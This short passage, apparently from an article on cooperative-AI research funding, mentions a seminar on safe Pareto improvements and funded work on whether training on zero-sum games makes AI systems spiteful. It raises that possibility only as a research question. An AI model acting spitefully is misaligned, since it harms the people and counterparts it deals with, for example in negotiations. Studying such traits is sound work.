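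The Cooperative AI Foundation supports some of the same research. It hosted a seminar by Nathaniel Sauerberg on when safe Pareto improvements exist, as part of its *Fellows' Spotlight* series. It also helped fund unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk on whether training on zero-sum games makes AI systems spiteful. The answer would be useful to a company training AI negotiators next year, and spite is one of the few traits that might still matter when expanding civilizations meet.
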